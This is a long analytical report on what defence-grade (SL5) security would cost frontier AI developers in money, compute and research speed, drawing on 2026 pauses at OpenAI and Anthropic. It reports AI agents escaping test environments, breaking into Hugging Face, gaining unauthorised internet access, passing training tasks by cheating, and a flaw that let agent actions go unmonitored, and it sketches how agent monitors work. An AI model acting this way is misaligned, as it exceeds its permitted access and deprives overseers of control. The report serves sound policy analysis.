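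Sharing information would probably add the least delay. The company could keep its own procedures, and an agency would warn it about particular people. New legal powers would depend on legislators, so a company could not count on having them by a particular date.

Classified contracts could let a company get government clearances for its staff, but new hires might have to wait for them. If a company hires 250 engineers a year who need top-level clearance and can do nothing useful until they have it, each month of waiting costs $8.3 million in salaries. A six-month wait would cost $50 million a year, about two-thirds of the $75 million cost of the security staff above. Provisional access, which the draft allows with extra safeguards, would reduce the waste.

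The contracts' requirements for the building might cost more than those for staff. If the contracts required the government to accredit the site, the company could no longer certify it itself, and a year's wait for accreditation could cost billions of dollars, based on the earlier estimate for a delayed gigawatt site. But the company could also gain access to encryption devices that meet a higher NSA standard and to the government's trusted chip suppliers, neither of which it can normally use.

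A national programme could spread some of these costs. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes one in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The programme would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings together.

US clearances would not solve the problem of screening technical staff who are not US citizens. The draft does not yet specify how to screen them, or staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard. If 200 of the 500 researchers in the escort example could not get clearance, the company would have to pay for about 29 escorts, at $4.3 million a year, or move those researchers to work outside the protected network.

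## How much research slows down

The security staff in the last example would cost about $75 million a year. The researchers they check and escort also lose time, and a 0.4 per cent slowdown on a hypothetical $20 billion research budget would waste about as much money. No AI developer has published a measurement of how much security slows its research, and the published estimates are opinions and illustrations.

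### How controls lengthen the research cycle

AI research runs in cycles. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the code, studies the result and decides what to try next. Strict security can add time to each of these steps.

The most direct delay is waiting for approval. Thiergart and colleagues require enclave code to be tested and signed, and a cautious company might also have a second person, picked at random, read every unusual command before it runs. The reading may take only twenty minutes, but the request can sit in a queue for hours. Monitoring tools also raise false alarms, which can lock a researcher's account until somebody clears it.

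Under defence-grade security, fewer people can use the newest model. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company could work with the weights in their daily research. If a company cut that to 30 people, the others would have to pass their experiments to one of the 30 or test their ideas on an older model, whose results may not hold for the new one.

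Limits on exporting results add extra rounds of jobs. If a chart from the enclave looks odd, the researcher cannot open the underlying data at her desk, so she has to write and submit another job and wait again.

Compartmentalisation stops teams from learning from each other. If a company divides 1,000 researchers into ten closed teams of 100, about 90 per cent of possible pairs of colleagues are in different teams and cannot discuss their work. Most of those pairs would never have done so anyway, but some researchers would have learned that their team's idea had already failed elsewhere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that probably only dozens of people at a developer need the key details of any one breakthrough, though more need the basic idea. If he is right, a company could restrict the details but share the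 basic idea, which would avoid much of the duplicated work.

AI assistants become less useful when they cannot reach the internet. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that AI tools had made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast by April 2026. By that estimate, engineers who lost the tools completely would work about 38 per cent more slowly. A developer behind an air gap could still run its own models inside the protected network, but those models could not look up current documentation online. A developer with weaker models would lose more, since its staff could no longer use a rival's model over the internet. Greenblatt thinks it possible that most of Google DeepMind's staff were using Anthropic's models.

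Developers may also have to give up ordinary office software. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)*, a paper on institutions for governing AI, many government sites ban personal devices and may not allow consumer tools such as Slack or Zoom. The paper predicts that comparable rules would slow research and make it harder for AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Losing an experienced researcher would slow a team for longer than adjusting to new software would.

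### A formula for the delay

A simple formula covers the waiting:

slowdown = added wait × share of experiments affected ÷ new average cycle

The slowdown is the share of research pace lost, which equals the average added wait divided by the new average cycle (the old cycle plus that wait). Suppose an experiment takes two working days from idea to result, and approval adds half a day. If every experiment needs approval, the average cycle grows to 2.5 days and the slowdown is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20 per cent, though each experiment takes 25 per cent longer. If only 30 per cent need approval, the average wait is 0.15 days, the cycle is 2.15 days and the slowdown is about 7 per cent.

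The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer experiments, always with a half-day wait. All the figures are illustrative.

| Length of the experiment | Every experiment waits | 30 per cent of experiments wait |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 50% | 23% |
| Two days | 20% | 7% |
| Ten days | 5% | 1.5% |

Approval delays slow short tests the most. Waiting a morning for approval barely affects a team that trains a model for ten days at a time, but it could halve the output of a team that runs a small test every few hours. A company could reduce the loss by approving a series of small tests in one request, provided the reviewer can tell in advance what the series might do.

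Mistakes in submissions slow research further. If reviewers send back a third of all submissions, each experiment needs 1.5 submissions on average, and the wait grows from half a day to three-quarters of a day. For the two-day experiment, this raises the slowdown from 20 to 27 per cent.

A code review adds no delay if the reviewer can finish it while the job is queuing for chips anyway. A researcher can also work on something else while she waits for a review. She may then finish as many experiments in a month as before, but each project takes longer. If a project's experiments take two days each and each depends on the last, a half-day wait before each one would reduce the number finished in 90 working days from 45 to 36.

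The formula also leaves out work that teams duplicate because they cannot talk to each other. If one experiment in ten repeats another team's work, the 7 per cent slowdown rises to about 16 per cent and the 20 per cent slowdown to 28 per cent. Compartmentalisation could therefore slow research more than approval queues do, and the effect would be harder to detect because nobody knows which experiments were unnecessary.

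Managers have the most control over the share of experiments that wait for review. The SL5 draft doesn't require a full human review for experiments outside the enclaves, so the share may stay low if a company can do most of its research outside them. It will be high if most experiments involve changing the newest model, however quickly the reviewers work.

### Why progress slows less than the staff do

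If a company's researchers work 20 per cent more slowly, its progress may slow by less than 20 per cent. Experiments need chips, and when chips are scarce, slower researchers may just spend less time waiting for them. Better models also come from larger training runs and more spending on data, which continue while researchers wait for approvals.

Greenblatt estimates that the 1.6-fold increase in engineering speed sped up AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent. Engineering is only part of research work, which is itself only one input to better methods, and he thinks better methods account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of total progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, estimates that AI systems that helped as much as making every employee ten times as fast would only about triple the pace of progress, because compute matters more than labour.

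Both guesses fit a simple rule:

pace of progress = (staff speed)^*a*

Staff speed is relative to today's, and *a* measures how strongly progress depends on it. Stein-Perlman's figures imply an *a* of about 0.48, and Greenblatt's imply 0.30 to 0.39. Applying the rule in reverse gives an illustrative estimate of how much progress would slow if staff worked more slowly.

| Staff slow down by | Progress slows by, if *a* = 0.30 | Progress slows by, if *a* = 0.48 |
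|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2% | 3% |
| 20% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% | 28% |

Both men were estimating the effect of a speed-up, and a slowdown may not have an equal and opposite effect. If researchers become so slow that chips stand idle for lack of experiments, progress could fall almost in proportion to the drop in their speed. Greenblatt's figure also covers only engineering. Rules that stop people sharing ideas affect the choice of what to try, and computing power cannot easily make up for bad choices.

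Security also reduces the number of usable chips. In the earlier example, encryption and idle machines left about 86,800 of 100,000. If the rest of progress depends on compute, with an exponent of 0.52 alongside Stein-Perlman's 0.48 for staff, losing those chips alone slows progress by about 7 per cent. Adding a 20 per cent staff slowdown raises the total to about 17 per cent. This involves no double counting, because the formula treats the lost chips and the waiting researchers separately.

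### When AI agents do much of the research

Agents shorten the research cycle, so waiting for a person takes up a larger share of it. Suppose an agent designs, runs and analyses a small experiment in two hours, and a human reviewer takes four hours to approve it. If every experiment needs approval, the agent's pace falls by 67 per cent. If one in ten does, its pace falls by 17 per cent. A six-minute automatic check on every experiment would reduce its pace by only 5 per cent.

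A developer that automates its research therefore has a strong reason to automate its reviews too. But a reviewing model may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code, and an attacker who has tampered with one may have tampered with both. Keeping a human reviewer for any job that touches the weights would limit the damage, and would slow research only slightly if such jobs were rare.

Restricting human access may slow research less as agents take over. Dean forecasts that the number of people with broad access to the leading American company's latest algorithmic secrets will rise to 2,000 by December 2026, then fall to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by the end of that year. He expects automated research to make this possible, because a company that relies on AI for most of the work can silo its remaining staff without losing much. In the same forecast, AI makes research twice as fast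 at the end of 2026 and 1,000 times as fast a year later, so any loss from siloing 2,000 people would be hard to see. The forecast is weak evidence about timing because it dates from April 2025 and belongs to a fictional scenario.

If agents did all the research, losing chips would slow progress more, because the agents run on chips too. A company that lost 13 per cent of its chips would have fewer agents as well as fewer experiments, and its progress would slow by nearly 13 per cent instead of about 7. Agents would also run into the cap on outgoing data, so good scheduling and a well-placed enclave boundary would probably help more than a faster approval desk.

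### What the published estimates rest on

People who work on AI companies' safety policies have also commented on how security slows research. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy, gives his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) spoke as policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The table compares their claims with those of the sources above.

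| Source | Claim about research speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | A 10 per cent slowdown | A hypothetical figure in an argument about competition between companies |
| Dean | No figure for a company's own security | His "slowdown" figures are for enemy sabotage |
| AI Lab Watch | SL5 would be very costly, especially by slowing development | Impressions from conversations with security people |
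| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | SL4 or SL5 would probably cause a severe loss of speed | Judgement, by comparison with government offices |
| *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* | State-proof security within two years would need a pause or something like it | Personal judgement of an Anthropic employee |
| Painter | A 30-person developer might have to stop its other work | One person's remark to him |

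The first row has the only number, 10 per cent, and Aschenbrenner does not derive it from any particular set of controls. The measures he recommends include moving all research staff into SCIFs and requiring several people to approve any code before it runs. If every two-day experiment needed approval, the average wait would have to stay under about 1.8 working hours to keep the slowdown within 10 per cent. A well-staffed review desk might manage that, but the other measures would add to the delay.

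Dean forecasts that in December 2027 cyberattacks from the other side will slow the leading American company by 5 per cent and its Chinese rival by 40 per cent. He doesn't estimate how much a company would slow itself by adopting SL5.

Karnofsky's claim is much stronger than Aschenbrenner's, but it concerns the transition to that level of security. He thinks the measures needed to stop the best-resourced states "seem incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the capabilities requiring such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. His view carries some weight because he had worked on the policy inside the company, but it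 also supports the decision he was defending, which was to drop an implied commitment to pause.

Painter's anecdote also concerns the transition. Someone told him that a company with 30 staff might have to put all of them on security and halt its research. The claim is second-hand, but it fits the earlier estimate that RAND's list of SL3 controls would take about 24 engineer-years, which is almost ten months of work for 30 people. A developer with 3,000 technical staff would spend less than 1 per cent of one year's work on the same list. Small developers would therefore lose a far larger share of their staff time, at least until they can buy ready-made security.

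Aschenbrenner argues that tightening security early and gradually slows research less than a sudden crackdown later. Dean reports a poll that partly supports this. Of 27 participants in a November 2024 security workshop, 15 disagreed that the US government could bring a whole frontier developer to SL5 in under six months, even with a dedicated budget of more than $100 billion. The poll suggests that a crackdown would be slow, but does not show that gradual tightening loses less research overall, because a company that starts early also works under the controls for longer. For example, a company that runs 10 per cent more slowly loses 3.6 months of research over three years and six months over five years, as much as it would lose in a complete six-month halt.

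### What secrecy cost in other fields

Most accounts of the Manhattan Project, the obvious comparison, cover why scientists accepted secrecy but include little about how much it slowed their research. Aschenbrenner writes that the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish their work on fission, in case German scientists used it. Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics, and most physicists resisted Szilard until the military danger became clear.

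The physicist Richard Feynman gave a more specific account in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. He supervised young army technicians who ran calculating machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer obtained permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months.

That is a ninefold increase in pace, but it comes from one man's memory of a small team, with no comparison group. The technicians also began improving their methods and working at night once they understood the purpose, so motivation probably explains part of the gain. AI researchers under compartmentalisation would still know that they were building AI models, and would lose only the details of other teams' work. The ninefold figure is therefore not a reasonable estimate for an AI company, but it does suggest that a company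 should explain the purpose of a task even when it hides the details.

In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War. He found that the secrecy orders reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones, but they also appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

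Those orders kept inventions from people outside the company or laboratory that made them. Leading AI developers have largely stopped publishing their most valuable methods, so much of the loss Gross measured may already have happened in AI. SL5 would mainly add secrecy inside a company. Gross found that people build less on ideas they cannot see, but his study gives no percentage that would apply to research teams within one company.

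Trading firms may be the closest modern comparison. People in the industry told Aschenbrenner that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet firms such as Jane Street keep their secrets and remain successful, so secrecy is compatible with fast, profitable research. But outsiders can't tell whether these firms would be faster without it, and their controls only need to stop competitors rather than intelligence services.

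An AI developer could measure part of its own slowdown quite cheaply. Its computer systems probably already record when a job is submitted and when it starts. The company could randomly assign similar, low-risk jobs to a fast or slow approval process, then compare how many experiments each group completed. This would measure approval delays well, but not the effects of hiring difficulties or lost conversations. Measuring the effect of lost conversations would require some teams to work in isolation for months.

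### Safety research may slow more

Security could delay safety research more than capability research. Safety researchers often need to study the most capable model available, because a weaker one may not have the dangerous behaviour they are looking for. They test whether monitoring systems catch the model misbehaving, try ways of training it to behave, and examine its internal computations. Many capability experiments, by contrast, can start on small models that need little protection.

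If 80 per cent of safety experiments and 30 per cent of capability experiments need approval, and approval adds a half-day wait to a two-day experiment, the research-cycle formula gives a slowdown of 17 per cent for safety research and 7 per cent for capability research. The gap could be wider if capability work depends heavily on chips. A 7 per cent staff slowdown would then reduce its progress by only about 3 per cent, while a safety team that needs few chips may lose the full 17 per cent. After a year, the safety team would have lost about 1.6 months more progress than the capability team. All these inputs are assumptions, and no company has published the shares of its experiments that need approval.

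The SL5 draft partly supports the worry, because it puts interpretability work under its strictest rules on code and exported data. Outside researchers would also lose remote access to the protected model, and independent testers would need vetting or an escort to work on site.

Some safety work would slow down less. Many tests only send the model questions and read its answers, which researchers can do from the wider protected network. A test that collects 10,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each produces 20 million tokens, which would take 42 minutes to leave the enclave under the looser cap from the earlier example and about 11 hours under the stricter one. Training and fine-tuning would face the same code rules as interpretability, so capability researchers who work on the newest model would lose time too.

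Isolation could also make some safety experiments possible. Aschenbrenner argues that developers should first build and test potentially uncontrollable systems in an air-gapped cluster. A company might reasonably refuse to run a dangerous experiment on an ordinary network but allow it on an isolated one, in which case security would speed up that research.

Companies can reduce the imbalance by reserving a share of weight access, reviewers and outgoing data for safety staff. If a reserved reviewer cut the safety team's wait from half a day to an hour, the team's slowdown would fall from 17 per cent to about 5. This would cost little compared with the secure building, but managers would have to decide on it before the approval queues formed, because a new access policy that favours the largest teams would probably leave safety researchers waiting longest.

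## What AI developers' own tightening has cost so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they tightened security, and their accounts are the nearest thing to field data on the resources and time this takes. The accounts include dates, staff numbers and the length of pauses but rarely the money spent, and each company chose what to disclose.

### The controls of 2025

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the standard comes from Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices block programs not on an approved list. Some code changes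 need extra reviews, and the most sensitive code needs cryptographic signatures. Anthropic also set preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, an early and much looser form of the cap in the SL5 draft.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and employees who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Because it excludes those employees, it probably falls short of RAND's SL3 on insiders. The costs of ASL-3 are therefore a poor guide to the cost of stopping an intelligence service.

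Anthropic reported no delay to any model and published little about cost. It had 5.2 per cent of its employees in security and related roles. At a hypothetical company of 4,000 people, that would be 208, compared with the 494 guards and security staff in the earlier SL5 example. Anthropic said its new code-review rules did not significantly slow engineering, partly because Claude helped to review routine changes. That claim covers only the code-review rules, and the company published no data to support it. The "moderate compute overhead" it mentioned comes from filters that stop users from getting help with biological weapons, not from measures that protect the weights.

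OpenAI tightened internal access at about the same time. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that only staff cleared for a sensitive project could discuss it in shared offices, that some rooms required a fingerprint scan, and that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline systems. According to people who spoke to the newspaper, access was at first all or nothing and later became more selective. OpenAI probably loosened the rules because they hindered work, but the newspaper did not estimate how much work was lost.

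### The measures of 2026

In 2026 both companies stopped work to improve their controls. Several of the steps came after AI agents reached systems outside their test environments.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped or moved | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Exposure to attack growing faster than defences | About 150 product engineers, some researchers, most new features | Until early summer for most teams | Teams returned after meeting security criteria |
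| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to those environments | About a month | Environments that passed a new review |
| OpenAI, July and August | Agents' attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Most training, with some small runs still on hold on 1 September |
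| Anthropic, August | Models' unauthorised access to outside systems | Hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Hacking tests and most training by 31 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model's access to the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Both, on 1 October, with internet access barred |
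| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard | Initial training of the next model; more than 100 staff | At least six weeks | Start planned for January 2027 |

### Anthropic moves its engineers

The April effort came before the summer's incidents and is closer to theft protection than most of the other measures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company had not designed its access rules for so many autonomous agents. Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity.

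The salaries were a modest cost. If 150 engineers worked on security for three months, they supplied 37.5 engineer-years, about one and a half times the illustrative 24 for RAND's whole SL3 list. At the $400,000 a year assumed earlier, their work cost $15 million. Anthropic did not say how many researchers also left model training for security work. The features that customers did not get may have been a larger loss, but Anthropic published no estimate of it.

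The month-long freeze on training environments, which set tasks for a model and score its answers, had a different purpose. Anthropic was adding them faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10 per cent, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The freeze probably improved the training as well as delaying it, so it is hard to count the whole month as a cost.

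After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused hacking tests and its higher-risk training environments while it built a system to block escape attempts. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, although some environments still needed manual review. Anthropic did not say what share of its computing power the pause affected.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release paused for two weeks. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great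 cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

A second concern was GPT-6 Astra, a model then in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra workloads needed stronger isolation and tighter network limits. Eleven days later, a significant number of them were still waiting to move to compliant systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so safety researchers did not have to wait behind the larger teams.

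OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and formally rated Astra critical on 1 September.

Outsiders cannot tell how much computing power the pauses wasted. If they idled a fifth of the chips at a one-gigawatt site for two weeks, the loss would be about $58 million, based on the earlier figure of $144 million a week for the whole site's hardware. But OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and could have given the idle chips other work, so the true loss may be much smaller. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation itself probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power.

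The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Staff therefore lost access to their best AI assistants as well as training time. If AI tools speed up engineers 1.6-fold, as Greenblatt guesses, engineers with no AI tools would lose about four days of work in 11. OpenAI's engineers probably lost less, because the pause covered only the most capable models.

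The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7 per cent of a year. That is a rough upper limit on how much they slowed OpenAI's reinforcement learning over the year. It is not an estimate of the company's overall slowdown, because other research continued during at least the first pause. The largest run was on hold for longer.

### The compute cost of watching agents

OpenAI currently estimates its monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", which matches press accounts. It says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

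The system's small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to larger automated investigators, which read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Keeping one engineer from each team on shift around the clock would take about 15 people, or $6 million a year, which is far less than the compute costs.

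The 20 per cent applies only to monitored work. If agents use 25,000 chips, their monitors use another 5,000, so monitoring takes a sixth of the combined 30,000. OpenAI has not published how much of its computing power runs monitored agents, so the next table shows the loss for three assumed shares of a 100,000-chip fleet. The dollar column uses the earlier hardware figures for a one-gigawatt site.

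| Share of chips running agents and their monitors | Chips used for monitoring | Cost per year at one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,700 | $125 million |
| 30% | 5,000 | $375 million |
| 60% | 10,000 | $750 million |

In the middle row, monitoring costs more each year than the 30 per cent premium on a secure building. Within the monitored pool, it also takes more than five times the 3 per cent of capacity assumed earlier for well-tuned encryption. Developers that automate more of their research would move down the table.

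A developer would pay most of this on top of the cost of SL5, because the draft does not yet specifically address misbehaving models. A company that let its agents work freely would need to watch them even if no foreign state wanted its weights.

### A training run delayed to protect weights

The clearest example of a delay caused by theft protection is one that Anthropic disclosed in its October filing for a stock-market listing. The company had delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against weight theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reported that the company warned investors such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a filing, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic lost any revenue.

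On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. It is unclear whether this is the same delay as the one in the October filing. If the two are separate, they total at least ten weeks. Amodei may extend the latest delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

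Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If 100 of them stayed for a year, their salaries would come to $40 million. The loss to research could be larger, because these people would otherwise have been improving the next model.

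Some of the work resembles parts of SL5. Anthropic now requires highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is also replacing outside software with its own, using Claude to write it faster. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If each fix took two hours, the total would be about 21 engineer-years, or $8.2 million, though AI tools may have done much of the work.

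A six-week delay is 11.5 per cent of a year. If all progress had stopped, Anthropic would have lost as much progress as if it had worked 11.5 per cent more slowly for a year. But small-scale research continued, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports, and Anthropic can train the model with any better methods that researchers find in the meantime. The finished model could therefore be six weeks late with less than six weeks of progress lost.

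Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Security and safety researchers can use the model once the company judges it safe for internal use. If the new model would speed up research by 10 per cent, Anthropic would lose about 1.4 days of progress by waiting 14 days, and 6 to 9 days by waiting the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. If the model would double the pace of research, the company would lose as many days of progress as it waited.

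### How much of this applies to state attackers

Most of the summer's measures were meant to contain the companies' own agents, but they overlap with controls against theft. An agent that has escaped its test environment and a hacker who has broken in both need a way through the internal network and out to the internet, which is harder to find when companies block outgoing traffic, isolate workloads and remove permanent access. None of the disclosures covers shielded buildings, a full air gap or the SL5 draft's five levels of staff vetting, so the earlier estimates for those remain untested.

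Estimates based on the pauses could overstate how much planned security would slow research. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work because they were adding controls to systems already in heavy use, and a site built with those controls would not need the same interruption. They also used part of the time to study the models' behaviour, which is alignment work. Anthropic's incidents in July happened in a testing partner's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the pauses that followed are little evidence of the delay that protecting weights would cause.

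The companies still got much less protection than SL5 would require. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their confinement and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since repaired every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. An SL5 attacker would have more time and better tools, so stopping one would presumably take more work than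 OpenAI had done by October.

### Did the companies lose ground?

Neither company fell behind immediately. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after restricting internal work on the model. Four days later, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's intelligence index.

These results are weak evidence of how much the pauses set the companies back, because both had done much of the work on their September models before August. Both also paused at about the same time, so they could each have lost a month without changing their relative positions. Google is a better comparison if it did not pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article and a weak source, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed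 first place on a coding index for the last of them. But Anthropic's delayed model would only have started training in November, so its absence cannot explain Google's position that month.

Revenue is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he mainly blames models that users disliked, rules on data retention and the strength of Astra, and mentions claims that customers use less AI at that time of year. The freeze on new features between April and early summer might also have contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from the others.

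Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He gives no figures in that passage, and he has an interest in presenting the company as willing to make sacrifices.

Comparing each model's planned release date with its actual one would be better evidence, though companies also change their schedules for reasons unrelated to security. Anthropic's November delay is the only case where a company has published both the original and revised start dates for training. If training begins in January, it will have started about six weeks late. The delay's effect on Anthropic's standing will not be clear until the model comes out, and even then, extra alignment work and any new methods added during the wait could make the model better than the one Anthropic would have started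 in November.

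## Whether a firm that hardens alone falls behind its domestic rivals

Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks, to January, without waiting for its American rivals to do the same. That is short compared with what SL5 might take, and many people in the industry doubt that one company can keep slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" prevents a company from doing so. The petition concerns the pace of AI development in general, and the signatures are evidence of what employees believe, not of what a slower company would lose.

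### A game between two firms

Suppose two equally good developers each decide whether to harden, and score the outcomes in illustrative points. Hardening costs a firm 2 points in money and staff. If only one firm hardens, it falls behind and loses customers worth another 3 points to its rival. Each firm's hardening also gives both firms 3 points each, because a theft from either could create a cheap foreign competitor or cause a disaster that brings a crackdown on the whole industry.

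| | Rival hardens | Rival does not harden |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hardens | 4 | −2 |
| Firm does not harden | 6 | 0 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each firm scores 2 points more by not hardening. Both firms reason this way, so neither hardens and each scores 0, although each would have scored 4 if both had hardened.

A firm will harden regardless of its rival if

its benefit from its own hardening + any private gain > direct cost + lost position

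In the example, 3 + 0 is less than 2 + 3, so the dilemma depends on security slowing research noticeably. If it didn't, hardening would lose a firm almost no position, and each firm would harden for its own sake. The dilemma also requires that customers don't pay extra for security and that they switch quickly to a slightly better model. If customers paid a firm more than 2 points extra for hardening, it would harden whatever its rival did.

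Another assumption is that one firm's hardening helps even if the other stays exposed. If the two models are equally good, a spy needs to steal only one. Suppose the shared benefit of 6 points per firm arrives only when both harden. Two hardened firms still get 4 points each, but a firm that leaves the hardening to its rival now gets only 3. Each firm would then prefer to harden if it were sure the other would. Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties or payments, but here reliable information about the rival might be enough.

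Google DeepMind's position is closer to this second game. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says its recommended security levels are effective only if the entire field applies them, and "of limited social utility if not". IFP describes the first game, in which a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it alone invests heavily in security. It adds that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a war, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer.

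### The commons argument

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls the problem a tragedy of the commons. He accepts that a 10 per cent slowdown from security measures, a hypothetical figure, might hurt one company in competition with others. But if every American company slowed equally, their ranking would not change, and the country would keep the lead over foreign rivals that it gained by working at 90 per cent of full speed. Without security, he argues, it would have no lead, because spies would steal everything immediately.

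That last step exaggerates the contrast, since spies rarely get everything and some usually get past security. The argument about domestic competition holds without that step, but only if all companies slow down by about the same amount. Identical rules could still change the ranking, because complying takes up a larger share of a small developer's staff time.

### How much a 1.8-month lag matters

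A developer that progresses 10 per cent more slowly for 18 months ends up 1.8 months, or nearly eight weeks, behind an otherwise equal rival. In Epoch AI's 2026 table of record-setting models, the median model held the record for about seven weeks. The next table compares the lag with that median for several slowdowns. Its 5 per cent row is roughly the slowdown in progress that would result from staff working 10 per cent more slowly, under the earlier rule with an exponent of 0.48. Its 17 per cent row comes from the earlier example that combined slower staff with lost chips. The lags are illustrative.

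| Slowdown in progress | Lag after 18 months | Lag as a multiple of a typical stay at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 months | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 1.1 |
| 17% | 3.1 months | 1.9 |

If hardening made a firm 10 per cent slower, a model that would have set a record could come out just as a rival's next model beat it. The firm would hold the record less often, and it would fall further behind every year it stayed that much slower.

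Falling behind would not necessarily make the firm fail. Benchmark records change hands so often that every leading developer spends much of its time behind. If three companies held the lead for equal amounts of time, each would be behind two-thirds of the time, and they would all still have customers. Many customers also choose on price, reliability or habit, which benchmark records do not reflect.

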